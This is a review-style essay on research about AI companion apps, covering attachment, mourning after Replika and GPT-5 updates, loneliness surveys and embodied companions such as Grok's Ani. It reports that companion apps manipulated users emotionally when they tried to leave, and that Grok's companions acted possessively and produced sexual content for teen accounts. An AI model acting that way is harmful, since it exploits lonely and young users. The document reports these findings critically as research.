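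The attitudes users bring to a chatbot seem to matter a good deal. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of companion apps and had 110 of them talk to a plain, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions. From the third week, their views of the two began to converge, and their opinions of their own companion strongly predicted their opinions of the new chatbot.

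This could mean that experienced users carry a way of relating from one agent to the next. It doesn't show that they had bonded with the generic chatbot after three conversations, since people can describe two agents in similar terms but care about only one. The study also had no comparison group of people without a companion, who might have warmed to the chatbot just as fast. Hwang and colleagues found that a companion's psychological impact was most closely associated with how much users thought it could think and act for itself, how engaged they were, and whether they felt it was aware of them. They argue that researchers have focused too much on human-likeness.

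### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano, of Princeton University, ran a randomised trial with 183 people recruited online. They assigned participants either to chat with Replika by text or, as a control, to play the *New York Times* word games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof and did their task 6.6 days a week on average. The analysis covers the 155 who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

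The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (measured by a questionnaire about friendships, family and belonging) or in how much they thought their daily task had affected their relationships. With groups of this size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of about 0.45. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a small one.

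The one difference was that people with Replika scored higher for wanting to connect after one week (1.95 against 1.46 out of 5) and after two (1.94 against 1.49), but not after three. The questions asked whether people wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to "right now". Guingrich and Graziano describe the higher scores as a rise in the desire to connect with other people, which would ease the worry that companions replace them, but a high score could equally mean that someone was feeling low.

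Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked what people had done since. Sixty-five from each group replied.

| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Continued after the trial | 14 (22%) | 40 (62%) |
| Still doing it four weeks later | 6 (9%) | 26 (40%) |

Replika was therefore less habit-forming than word games for people who had not sought it out. This is reassuring about the average person, though word games are unusually habit-forming because a new puzzle appears every day. The result is also weak evidence about the six people still using Replika, who might have been enjoying a harmless pastime or becoming dependent on it.

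### Why the role of anthropomorphism is unproven

People differed in ways the averages did not show. Those who had a stronger desire to connect at the start attributed more human qualities to Replika (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier people did not (0.03). People who saw Replika as more human also reported that it had affected their relationships more (0.52). Guingrich and Graziano conclude that anthropomorphism is a mediator. In their model, wanting to connect leads people to humanise the chatbot, which leads to a larger impact on their social lives. This path accounts for a little over half of the total association between wanting to connect and social impact.

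The trial can't establish that seeing Replika as human-like improved people's relationships, because the researchers randomly assigned people to Replika or word games but measured anthropomorphism without varying it. People who humanised Replika may have differed from the rest in other ways. Suppose 100 people use Replika and 50 of them are enthusiastic about AI. Among the enthusiasts, 80% rate Replika as human-like and 80% say it helped their relationships. Among the other 50, 20% give each answer. If the two answers are unrelated within each group, 68% of the people who rate Replika as human-like will say it helped, compared with 32% of those who don't. Anthropomorphism would seem to improve relationships even though it had no effect.

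This worry is realistic because attitudes to AI on the first day of the trial were among the best predictors of who would humanise Replika. Cause and effect could also be reversed, with people coming to see Replika as more human because they felt it had helped them.

The results for the word games are a further reason for doubt. Some people attributed human qualities to the games too, and in the same model, the link between doing so and reporting a social impact was about as strong for the games (0.31) as for Replika (0.30). Seeing human qualities in a word game is unlikely to change someone's family life, so part of the link may come from people who give high ratings to everything.

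The impact was also only what people perceived. Those who humanised Replika more did not score differently on the social health questionnaire. The paper calls its finding a possible cause for concern, but these users mostly reported that Replika had helped their relationships.

A better test would randomly assign people to versions of a companion that differ in how human they seem. The Kirk trial came close. Its warmer models made people more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious but had no clear effect on social health.

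### The update of February 2023

In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika without warning, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adults outside Italy lost the feature too, and some felt that their partner had rejected them. The feature had been for paying subscribers, but other users also complained that their companions' personalities had changed. Italy fined Luka 5 million euros in 2025, and the app was still banned there in September 2026, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

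Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues used the update as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that lets them compare people before and after it. They did the same with ChatGPT's switch from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had announced that change in advance, and many users found the new model colder. The team used software to classify 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each change.

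| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The reaction was stronger on the Replika forums, as one would expect if people form closer bonds with a companion than with an assistant. However, the updates also differed, since Replika's abruptly removed sexual intimacy, while the other changed a model's tone after an announcement.

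The percentages can't show how many users were upset. In the team's earlier analysis of 12,793 Replika posts, daily posts rose from about 93 to 374 after the update, so many of the unhappy posts may have come from people who had no reason to write before. The team also read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. Sixty-five did express sadness, and 40 connected it to having lost their Replika altogether. These posts are good evidence that some users' grief was real, but they only weakly indicate how common it was. Mentions of mental health in that analysis rose fivefold but still appeared in only 0.65% of posts, and such posts are not clinical assessments, as De Freitas told Boles.

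### Mourning and the sense of a different companion

Anger at losing a paid feature can look like grief, so the team asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things they cared about no longer existed. The users expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more (64 out of 100) than any other product. Only a pet scored higher for mourning (75). These users were probably more devoted than most, because the team recruited them from Replika's official online communities with the help of the company's chief executive. They also gave a favourite brand 47 for mourning, which suggests that some of them used the word loosely.

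A separate experiment tested whether a change in a companion's manner can cause such feelings. The researchers randomly assigned 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and rejecting. Average mourning was 8 out of 100 with no change and 51 with the cold companion. When the scenario also let users go back to the old version, the average for the cold companion was 39.

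Even improvements could upset people. In another experiment, the researchers randomly divided 302 users into three groups. One group imagined that their companion could now talk to thousands of people at once and was in love with more than 600 of them. They agreed that it was technically more capable, but their mourning averaged 40, compared with 21 in the group that imagined it only understood language better and 14 in the group that imagined no change.

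De Freitas and colleagues explain these reactions as mourning for a companion that no longer seems to be the same individual. As with anthropomorphism, the researchers measured this mediator but did not assign it. The evidence here is somewhat stronger, because randomly giving some participants the option to go back reduced both the sense of a changed identity and the mourning. But participants were imagining an update, and they may be poor at predicting how they would feel a month later.

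After the backlash, Luka's chief executive promised to give existing users their old partners back. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) write in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that people get no closure when an update, a safety measure or a shutdown ends a relationship, and that no platform has deliberately designed for these endings. Judging by the experiment, an option to keep the old version would help, but mourning was still more than twice as high with that option as when nothing changed.

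### Whether the bond is attachment

De Freitas argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that people's relationships with AI companions meet all four of Bowlby's conditions for attachment: seeking closeness to the attachment figure, turning to it for comfort, drawing confidence from it (the secure base) and suffering when separated from it.

The evidence is strongest for separation distress, because of how users reacted to the updates, but there is also some for comfort-seeking. In one survey, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped to prevent them from taking their own lives. In experiments, talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness, but the benefit did not grow over a week of daily use. Some of the 14 Replika users in an interview study kept the app open while they worked or made it part of going to bed. People do the same with the radio, so the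 habit alone is weak evidence of closeness. Stronger evidence comes from another survey, in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though not as close as to a family member.

De Freitas concedes that the evidence is weakest for a secure base. One study cited in support is the Guingrich and Graziano trial, where the benefit was self-reported and only correlated with anthropomorphism. Another found that students who used a wellness companion for six weeks felt more connected to their university, but it compared them with students who got no app.

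Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues were more sceptical in their *Addictive Behaviors Reports* review of 12 studies of robots, scripted chatbots and language models. They judged that people can form meaningful bonds with all of these, but that the studies show neither true attachment nor a distinct addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, quotes Impram as saying that researchers use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for very different experiences, so the team looked at what each study had measured.

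The review has weaknesses. It is a narrative review of a small, incomplete set of studies from 2010 to 2025, and the team had to reconstruct how it had chosen them because the original search records were lost. It also ends before the mourning research, the best evidence for separation distress, appeared in its final form in 2026.

Even so, the sceptics have the stronger argument about strict attachment. De Freitas's evidence for the four conditions comes from different groups: Reddit users for distress, interviewees for closeness, and experimental participants for comfort. This shows that each condition can occur with a companion, but not that one person's bond with one companion meets all four. Someone might grieve for a lost Replika without ever having gained confidence from it.

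Better questionnaires may not settle the matter if they don't measure Bowlby's conditions. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes the AI Attachment Scale, which its developers tested on 1,259 people. The scale covers emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and giving AI moral consideration. Only emotional closeness, which includes comfort, overlaps much with Bowlby's conditions. A convincing study would ask the same users about all four conditions over several months, and would survey some of them before and after an unwanted change to the app.

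### Whether it is addiction

Some researchers see signs of addiction in the same events. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares users' grief and anger in 2023 to withdrawal, but acknowledges that the users may not have had a diagnosable condition. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose separate types of addiction for escapist role-play, artificial companions and endless pursuit of information. *Human 2.0?* describes research in which users said that AI companions can become addictive. But *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* points out that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

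Distress after a loss is poor evidence of addiction, because people also grieve for friends and pets. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* requires impaired control or harm to daily life even for dependence. The Reddit analyses did not establish whether Replika users had tried and failed to cut down before the update, or had neglected work or friends, which would matter more than how sad they were afterwards.

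The word-game trial doesn't settle the question either. Few participants kept using Replika, but a small minority of users could still develop a serious problem, as happens with gambling.

The design of an app can also make it harder to leave. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which gave emotionally manipulative replies when users tried to end a conversation. Some replies made users feel guilty for neglecting the companion, and in one role-played reply the character grabbed the user's wrist. In an experiment, such tactics kept people talking longer. De Freitas suggests that they work by making users feel responsible for a companion that seems distressed. If so, some users may stay because they want to give care rather than because they need it, and questionnaires about craving or comfort would miss this. One woman felt sorry for Laura, the exercise coach,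 even though Laura made no such appeals.

### Whether the figure on the screen matters

There is little direct evidence that Replika's 3D figure strengthens the bond. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Laestadius and colleagues analysed forum posts by Replika users and listed a human-like appearance and Replika's expressions of intense need among the factors that may encourage dependence. Posts alone can't separate the effect of the figure from that of what it says. Torres cites research in which too much human-likeness felt "fake" to some users and made them less engaged.

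The updates suggest that conversation matters more than looks. The 2023 change affected what Replikas would say, and users felt they had lost their companion even though its avatar was still on the screen. People also mourned GPT-4, which had no avatar, so a bond can form without one. It is still unclear whether an avatar makes a bond stronger or quicker to form. Guingrich and Graziano's trial couldn't test this because all its participants used the same app and chatted by text.

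Nobody seems to have tested what happens when an update changes the face of a companion someone has used for several months but leaves its conversation alone. De Freitas and colleagues came closest, in a further experiment that compared different kinds of change to a companion. Participants thought its identity changed less when it lost its facial expressions than when it turned cold or stopped erotic role-play. But they were again only imagining the change, and the companion that lost its expressions still had its face.

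## A year of companion use, loneliness and time with other people

In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, using Replika for three weeks did not change people's average loneliness. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness did not differ significantly between people who used different versions of ChatGPT. Harm or benefit may take longer to appear, but the only studies lasting a year are surveys, which record what people choose to do.

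These surveys tend to find that people who use chatbots for company are lonelier or less happy than others. One explanation is displacement, in which the chatbot takes up time users would have spent with people. Another is that lonely people are more likely to seek out a chatbot. A third possibility is that each conversation briefly relieves loneliness while the habit slowly makes the user lonelier.

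### A twelve-month survey in four countries

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tested whether chatbot use comes before loneliness or after it. They ran four surveys, four months apart. Half of the participants lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four.

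Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months and how emotionally isolated they had felt. Social purposes included companionship, regular conversation and advice on life decisions, so someone who had asked ChatGPT whether to change jobs could count as a social user. Between 26% and 30% of people reported some social use in each survey.

People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and those who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated by the next. In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk described both effects as small and about equal, and warned against calling the pattern a "spiral".

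The result also depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. They measured emotional isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a significant fall in connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes this to social connection being a more stable trait, which chatbots would be slower to change. That is plausible, but the evidence that chatbot use increases loneliness still rests on one question. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger because it holds for both measures.

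### How a panel survey estimates each direction

Suppose 200 people answer two surveys four months apart. They rate their isolation from 1 to 7 and report how many days a week they talk to a chatbot for company. To keep the example simple, everyone starts with an isolation score of 2 or 5 and uses a chatbot either zero or three days a week.

| First survey | People | Average isolation, second survey | Average days of use, second survey |
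|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation 2, no use | 80 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Isolation 2, three days | 20 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Isolation 5, no use | 50 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Isolation 5, three days | 50 | 4.7 | 2.8 |

In the second survey, the original users average 4.1 for isolation and the original non-users average 3.0. Most of this gap is because isolated people were more likely to use a chatbot to begin with. To estimate the effect of use, a researcher compares users and non-users who started out equally isolated. The users end up 0.3 points more isolated in both comparisons (2.5 against 2.2, and 4.7 against 4.4).

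The researcher also tests whether isolation predicts later chatbot use. Among people who started with the same amount of use, those who were more isolated at the start used the chatbot on 0.6 more days a week by the second survey (1.0 days against 0.4 in one comparison, and 2.8 against 2.2 in the other).

Real answers vary much more, so researchers usually make both comparisons with a pair of equations:

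later isolation = a + b × earlier isolation + c × earlier use

later use = d + e × earlier use + f × earlier isolation

Here c is the estimated effect of use on isolation and f is the estimated effect of isolation on use. In the example, c is 0.1 points per day of use, and f is 0.2 days per point of isolation.

People who give the same answer in the first survey may differ in how isolated they usually feel. For example, two people might both rate their isolation as 3 in January, but one would normally say 4 and has had a good month, while the other would normally say 2 and has had a bad month. If the first person uses a chatbot and both are back to normal by May, the chatbot will seem to have made its user lonelier. A single question is especially prone to this error because one answer is only a rough guide to how someone usually feels. With four surveys, researchers can reduce the problem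 by comparing each person's answers with their own average.

More surveys can't rule out that an outside event, such as a close friend moving away, leads to both chatbot use and isolation. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as a relocation, a breakup or becoming a parent, and found that these did not lead to more chatbot use. This makes that explanation less likely, but a list of major events misses friendships that gradually weaken.

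About 70% of respondents reported no social use of chatbots in any given survey, so the study had many non-users to compare with users, although De Freitas criticises it in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* for having no control group without AI. Its main weakness is that the non-users had chosen not to use chatbots socially.

### Less time with other people

*Living with AI Companions* tested the displacement explanation more directly. The researchers surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. In the follow-up, the researchers also asked how much time people spent with others in person. They measured wellbeing with six statements about subjects such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging.

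People who used the app more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with others (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (about 0.14). These are standardised coefficients, which give the expected difference in one measure, in standard deviations, when another is one standard deviation higher. Multiplying them gives the estimated effect of use on wellbeing through lost company:

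−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.02

This effect is tiny. The paper's estimates suggest that lower in-person contact accounts for only about 30% of the estimated total link between use and wellbeing, although the abstract states that it mainly explains the link. The part of the link that did not go through in-person contact was −0.06, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

A bigger problem is that the researchers measured time with others only at the follow-up, at the same time as the use and wellbeing it was supposed to connect. The results would look the same if people had lost touch with friends for another reason and then turned to the app. Intensity of use in the first survey had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later.

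The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers had recruited them. Happier people and more intensive users were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this but could not correct for differences they had not measured.

The study is more informative about how use develops. People who used the app intensively at the start used it more for companionship a year later (0.32), even after the researchers accounted for earlier companionship use. People who start using a companion app for fun may therefore come to rely on it for company.

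De Freitas cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which a third had chosen an AI companion over a person for an important or serious conversation. This is direct evidence that AI replaces some conversations, but it doesn't show that these teenagers talked to people less overall.

### Confiding in a companion

Some of the same researchers examined what users tell their companions. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), by Yutong Zhang and colleagues, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, about 240 of whom also shared their chat histories. People who used the app mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower on wellbeing than other users (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). The paper labels this coefficient as standardised, but judging from the other published figures, it seems to be about half a point on a seven-point scale.

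Among people who mainly used the app for companionship, those who disclosed more had lower wellbeing (−0.30 for each standard deviation of disclosure), while among other users, those who disclosed more had slightly higher wellbeing (0.08). But this difference of 0.38 was not significant when the researchers identified companionship users from how people described their relationship with the chatbot.

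In these users' chat histories, 61% of the conversations with a high level of disclosure involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People in that state probably had low wellbeing before they opened the app. The survey therefore fits distress leading people to confide at least as well as it fits confiding making them feel worse. A survey at one point in time cannot show that using AI made people lonelier, although Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* that many people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI".

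Zhang and colleagues report that the negative link between companionship and wellbeing was stronger among more intensive users. This was mainly because intensive use went with higher wellbeing among people who used the app for other purposes (0.30). Among companionship users, intensity of use had almost no relationship with wellbeing (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). Heavy companionship users therefore had lower wellbeing than other heavy users, but about the same wellbeing as light companionship users.

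### Fifteen minutes of relief

Experiments provide better evidence of a short-term benefit. In 2023, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues randomly assigned people to different 15-minute activities and measured their loneliness before and after (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, 2024).

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting with a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
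| Texting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The standardised improvement was small in both cases, 0.25 with the chatbot and 0.24 with the person. People who talked to the chatbot felt less lonely afterwards than they had predicted, so their expectations alone are unlikely to explain the result. The researchers excluded about half of the people they recruited, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question, but the results were similar with these people included.

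The human partners in the experiment were strangers from the same online marketplace for paid tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend. In a second experiment, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. It relieved their loneliness each time, but the relief did not build up from one day to the next.

### Users who seem to do well

Some users may also benefit even when the average user does not. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024), in *Chatbot Companionship*, surveyed 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. People who had longer sessions were slightly lonelier (r = 0.10), but session length accounted for only about 1% of the variation in loneliness. Personality, social network size and problematic use were more strongly related to loneliness.

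The researchers used software to sort the users into seven profiles, including "Fulfilled Dependent" and "Socially Challenged Frequent" users. Some heavy users were less lonely than average. However, the software sorted people partly by loneliness, so it would have found lonely and less lonely groups even if chatbots had no effect.

In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) avoided this problem by grouping 467 people who used text-based AI socially according to how they related to it, without using loneliness, and then comparing how lonely the groups were. The most closely bonded group was the least lonely, averaging 2.63 out of 7, compared with 4.05 for those who treated the AI most like an object. But the closely bonded group had only about 30 people, and group membership explained just 4% of the variation in loneliness.

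The profiles explained much more (34%) of the variation in how well people felt the AI met their need for closeness and care. Users can apparently find a relationship with an AI satisfying without being much less lonely in the rest of their lives. They also don't need to believe it has feelings, since even the most closely bonded group rated its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and fear at an average of only 3.94 out of 7.

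Two surveys from Asia are more favourable to companions. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, especially if they had few human connections. But among these users, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large Japanese survey in which companion users reported higher wellbeing, and the link was strongest among lonely people. The American study of Character.AI users, by contrast, found no sign that companionship made up for a small social network. These surveys can't show whether the results differ because of age, culture, the products or the people who chose to use them.

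### A fellow student or a supportive chatbot

Dunn also worked on the two-week trial in which researchers randomly assigned 296 new students to text a human peer, text a chatbot called Sam or keep a one-sentence daily journal. They instructed Sam to listen actively, show empathy and behave like a friend.

Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, 404 Media reports. People sent eight to ten messages a day whether their partner was a student or Sam, so more frequent contact does not explain the larger drop with human partners. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, according to UBC, but this did not make them less lonely by the end.

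Sam's messages showed more empathy than those of the human partners, but students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a person, according to *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026). The researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it.

A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. A third of the students with a human partner exchanged contact details at the end, and the pairs had met briefly in person before they started texting. De Freitas also points out that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The trial is good evidence that students benefit from being introduced to one another, but weaker evidence that they need human empathy.

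The study could also have missed a small benefit from the chatbot. With about 100 students in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of about 0.4, which is larger than the 0.25 that De Freitas and colleagues found after one conversation. Most of the students were not very lonely, and Dunn says that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

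### Which explanation fits best

The evidence best supports the idea that lonely people choose companions. Folk and Dunn found that loneliness predicted later chatbot use on both of their measures, and Character.AI users with fewer close ties were more likely to use the app for companionship. The Replika trial found no harm, which also fits this explanation, though three weeks may be too short for harm to develop.

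The best causal evidence for displacement comes from the trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks and spent more time with other people, but they had mostly used it for practical tasks. Displacement is more likely when people use AI more heavily than participants did in the month-long trials. The social users whom Sahandi and Banks studied averaged 5.5 hours a week, and some spent far longer. The Character.AI follow-up is consistent with displacement, but it found only a tiny effect and could not establish which change came first.

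There is good evidence that chatbots bring brief relief, but only weak evidence that they cause harm slowly. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are fine for someone who is starving but a poor substitute for better food. The results for the students who used Sam only partly fit this comparison. Their mood improved without any lasting fall in loneliness, but they ended up no lonelier than those who wrote in a journal. The evidence that harm builds up over a year comes mainly from Folk and Dunn's single question about isolation. To test for both effects properly, researchers would need to measure the same people's loneliness after individual conversations and again over many months.

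These explanations can all be true at once. A lonely person might turn to a companion, feel better each evening and gradually see less of other people.

### Why a lifelike body might change the result

The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues and the student trial used only text, Sahandi and Banks studied users of text-based AI, and Folk and Dunn asked about chatbots in general. None of these studies compared agents with and without a body, so they can only suggest how a lifelike companion would affect people over a year.

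De Freitas and colleagues found that the relief came largely from feeling heard. An attentive face might strengthen that feeling, but it could also make the companion more absorbing and leave less time for other people. Xiang and Kikuchi caution that results from virtual agents may not apply to physical robots, because a robot's body may change how much people disclose and how much social pressure they feel. Students in the Blossom trial did confide more in a robot than in a text chatbot. The Character.AI surveys can't show whether confiding more would help or harm lonely users, because they don't separate the effects of confiding from the effects of the distress that leads people to confide.

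## Companions with 3D bodies on the screen and in the room

Companies already sell companions with animated bodies. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added animated 3D characters to its chatbot, Grok. The best known is Ani, a flirtatious blonde woman in the style of anime.

### What Ani can do

Ani speaks aloud while the figure on the screen moves and changes expression. According to Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature*, the voice displays emotion and the characters follow conversational cues better than earlier products of this kind. Desmarais (2025) reported that Ani would strip to underwear on command. The other character at launch was Rudi, a red panda that tells bedtime stories or, in a second version, swears at the user.

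Ani's voice and conversation are human-like, but the face is a cartoon. Researchers would therefore learn little about photorealistic faces or the uncanny valley, even from a good study of Ani's users.

Other products show the figure outside the phone screen. Replika can already show its figure in the user's surroundings. Hamada and Gu mention a companion, announced by the hardware maker Razer in January 2026, that appears as a 5.5-inch hologram on a desk.

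### Rewards for coming back

xAI designed its characters to change as a subscriber builds a "relationship" with them, according to MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*. The app keeps a relationship level for each user, and Social Media Today reported that sexual conversation becomes available only above a certain level.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes these rewards in more detail. The organisation, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, tested Grok from November 2025 to January 2026 using accounts for fictional teenagers. Users raised their relationship level by spending time talking to a companion and doing things it "likes", and they unlocked clothing for it by keeping a streak of regular use. The app also sent notifications inviting them back, sometimes to continue a sexual scenario. The companions acted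 possessively and compared themselves with the user's real friends.

Some problems appeared only after prolonged conversations. The version of Rudi meant for teenagers, for example, began to answer in the adult characters' voices and produce sexual content.

Common Sense Media concludes that the rewards create dependency. This is plausible, since De Freitas's experiment found that emotional appeals at the end of a conversation kept people talking longer. But the testers recorded the app's behavior and didn't follow real users, so their work can't show how many people become dependent.

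The rewards also make Ani a poor test of how a body affects users. Someone who opens the app every day may be fond of the character or may just want to keep a streak going. In a trial that compared Replika with word games, the games held people's interest better, even though they have no face. But a body does let developers offer rewards that a text chatbot can't, such as clothes to unlock.

### Who uses Ani

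Little reliable information exists about Ani's users. In June 2026, The Information cited two former xAI employees as saying that adult content made up more than half of Grok's traffic, according to Herald Business. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) puts the share at "well over half". These figures cover all of Grok, including requests for pornographic images and videos, so they don't show how many people talk to Ani or what they want from the character.

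By September 2026, xAI was calling itself SpaceXAI. Its *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) describes a different kind of long-term agent, which does office tasks such as drafting emails. It is unclear how much Ani has changed since Common Sense Media's tests, or how many people still use it. No published study seems to have followed Ani's users over time.

### Seventeen users imagine a companion in the room

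*If I Can See You* (Chen, Zhan and Jin, 2026) is a small study of what people expect from an AI companion that appears in the room rather than on a screen. Its 17 adult participants, including one Ani user, came from Reddit forums about AI companions. Ten had used a companion for more than a year. Twelve described theirs as a close friend and five as a romantic partner. At least ten already used an app with a visible figure, so for most of them, having that figure in the room was the new part.

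The researchers asked participants to imagine, rather than actually try, seeing their companion through mixed-reality glasses, which display computer graphics as part of the wearer's real surroundings. For three weeks, participants kept a diary of everyday situations in which they used their companion or could imagine using it, often with photos. The researchers then used generative AI to add the companion to some of the photos and interviewed each participant about the results for around an hour.

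Sixteen of the 17 participants expected comfort from a companion they could see nearby. One man thought he would feel more accountable if it took up space. The companion did not have to look human, and one woman wanted a ball of blue flame that pulsed as it spoke. But participants also expected a companion with a body to be intrusive, and their preferences depended on where they were. Each row of the table gives one person's preference.

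| Situation | Preferred form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Voice only | A figure could distract the user and food might burn |
| Reviewing notes | Voice only | A figure would be distracting |
| In the bath | Text only | A 3D figure nearby would be too intimate |
| Restaurant with strangers | An animal, such as a lion | Strangers might disapprove of a human-looking AI |
| Classroom | Human-sized figure | People there are used to AI |

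The woman who would only text from the bath also said a companion approaching silently would scare her. She wanted to hear footsteps so she would know where it was.

Participants also thought a visible companion would be easier to understand, for example because it could point at an object while explaining it, but that a fixed body would leave them less to imagine. The Ani user said that with a voice alone the user can picture anything, whereas a virtual body might have only a few movements, such as spinning or waving. Laura, the exercise coach, had the same limitation. He had used Ani for less than six months, but his may be one of the few comments in the study that draw on experience of an animated companion.

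Participants disagreed on whether a companion's appearance should change over the years. Some wanted it to age with them and thought this would bring them closer, while others feared that an older face would take away what they loved about it. Six would accept new clothes as long as the character stayed recognisable. Replika users mourned companions whose personality had changed even though their appearance had not. These interviews suggest that some people would mind a new face too, but no participant had experienced that change.

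### The risks they foresaw

Participants thought a body could make people more dependent on a companion and less interested in other people. One said a voice keeps reminding users they are not talking to a human, while a body might persuade them they don't need human help. The Ani user expected that dating a real person would damage his relationship with an embodied companion, and that real partners might seem flawed by comparison. But he thought a companion could help people with social difficulties practise conversation.

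Participants also expected to confide more in a companion they could see. One considered this riskier than emotional harm, because hurt may fade while leaked secrets can be used for blackmail years later. Some worried about what the companion would say if other people could see it too and asked about its user. Others feared that strangers would judge them for being with it.

Bad advice could also become physically dangerous. One man said he might follow a companion without question if it pointed him in the wrong direction, even away from an exit in an emergency. Users may already trust a faulty adviser for too long, and someone who is walking has less time to check its directions.

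In the interviews, Chen and colleagues prompted some of these answers by giving participants a list of risks from earlier research, including dependency and loss of privacy, and asking them to rank the risks and say how a body might make them worse. The study can't show how likely any of these risks are, and the researchers acknowledge that the pictures may have steered people's reactions. They call a body in the room a "relational escalation", which is a reasonable hypothesis but not something they observed. The diaries are more useful for finding problems that a standard questionnaire would miss, such as a companion in the bathroom or a stranger asking it about its user.

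### Augmented reality and offline relationships

*The Dual Impact of AI Emotional Intelligence on Users*, by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria in *Psychology & Marketing*, examines whether an empathetic chatbot can improve a person's mood while harming their social life. The experiments were randomised, but participants also had to imagine the companion.

In the first experiment in *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026), 167 students imagined feeling lonely, read about a chatbot that gave either empathetic or generic replies, and rated how they expected to feel. Those who read about the empathetic chatbot expected better psychological wellbeing but less connection with the people around them. Feeling close to the chatbot statistically accounted for both effects.

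The second experiment divided 350 students into four groups, which differed in whether the chatbot was empathetic or less empathetic and whether it appeared in text or augmented reality. The augmented-reality groups watched a video demonstration and imagined the chatbot sitting beside them (Petrova, 2026, *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*). When the chatbot was empathetic, augmented reality made students feel closer to it than text did. Augmented reality also strengthened both expected effects, including the fall in students' interest in offline relationships.

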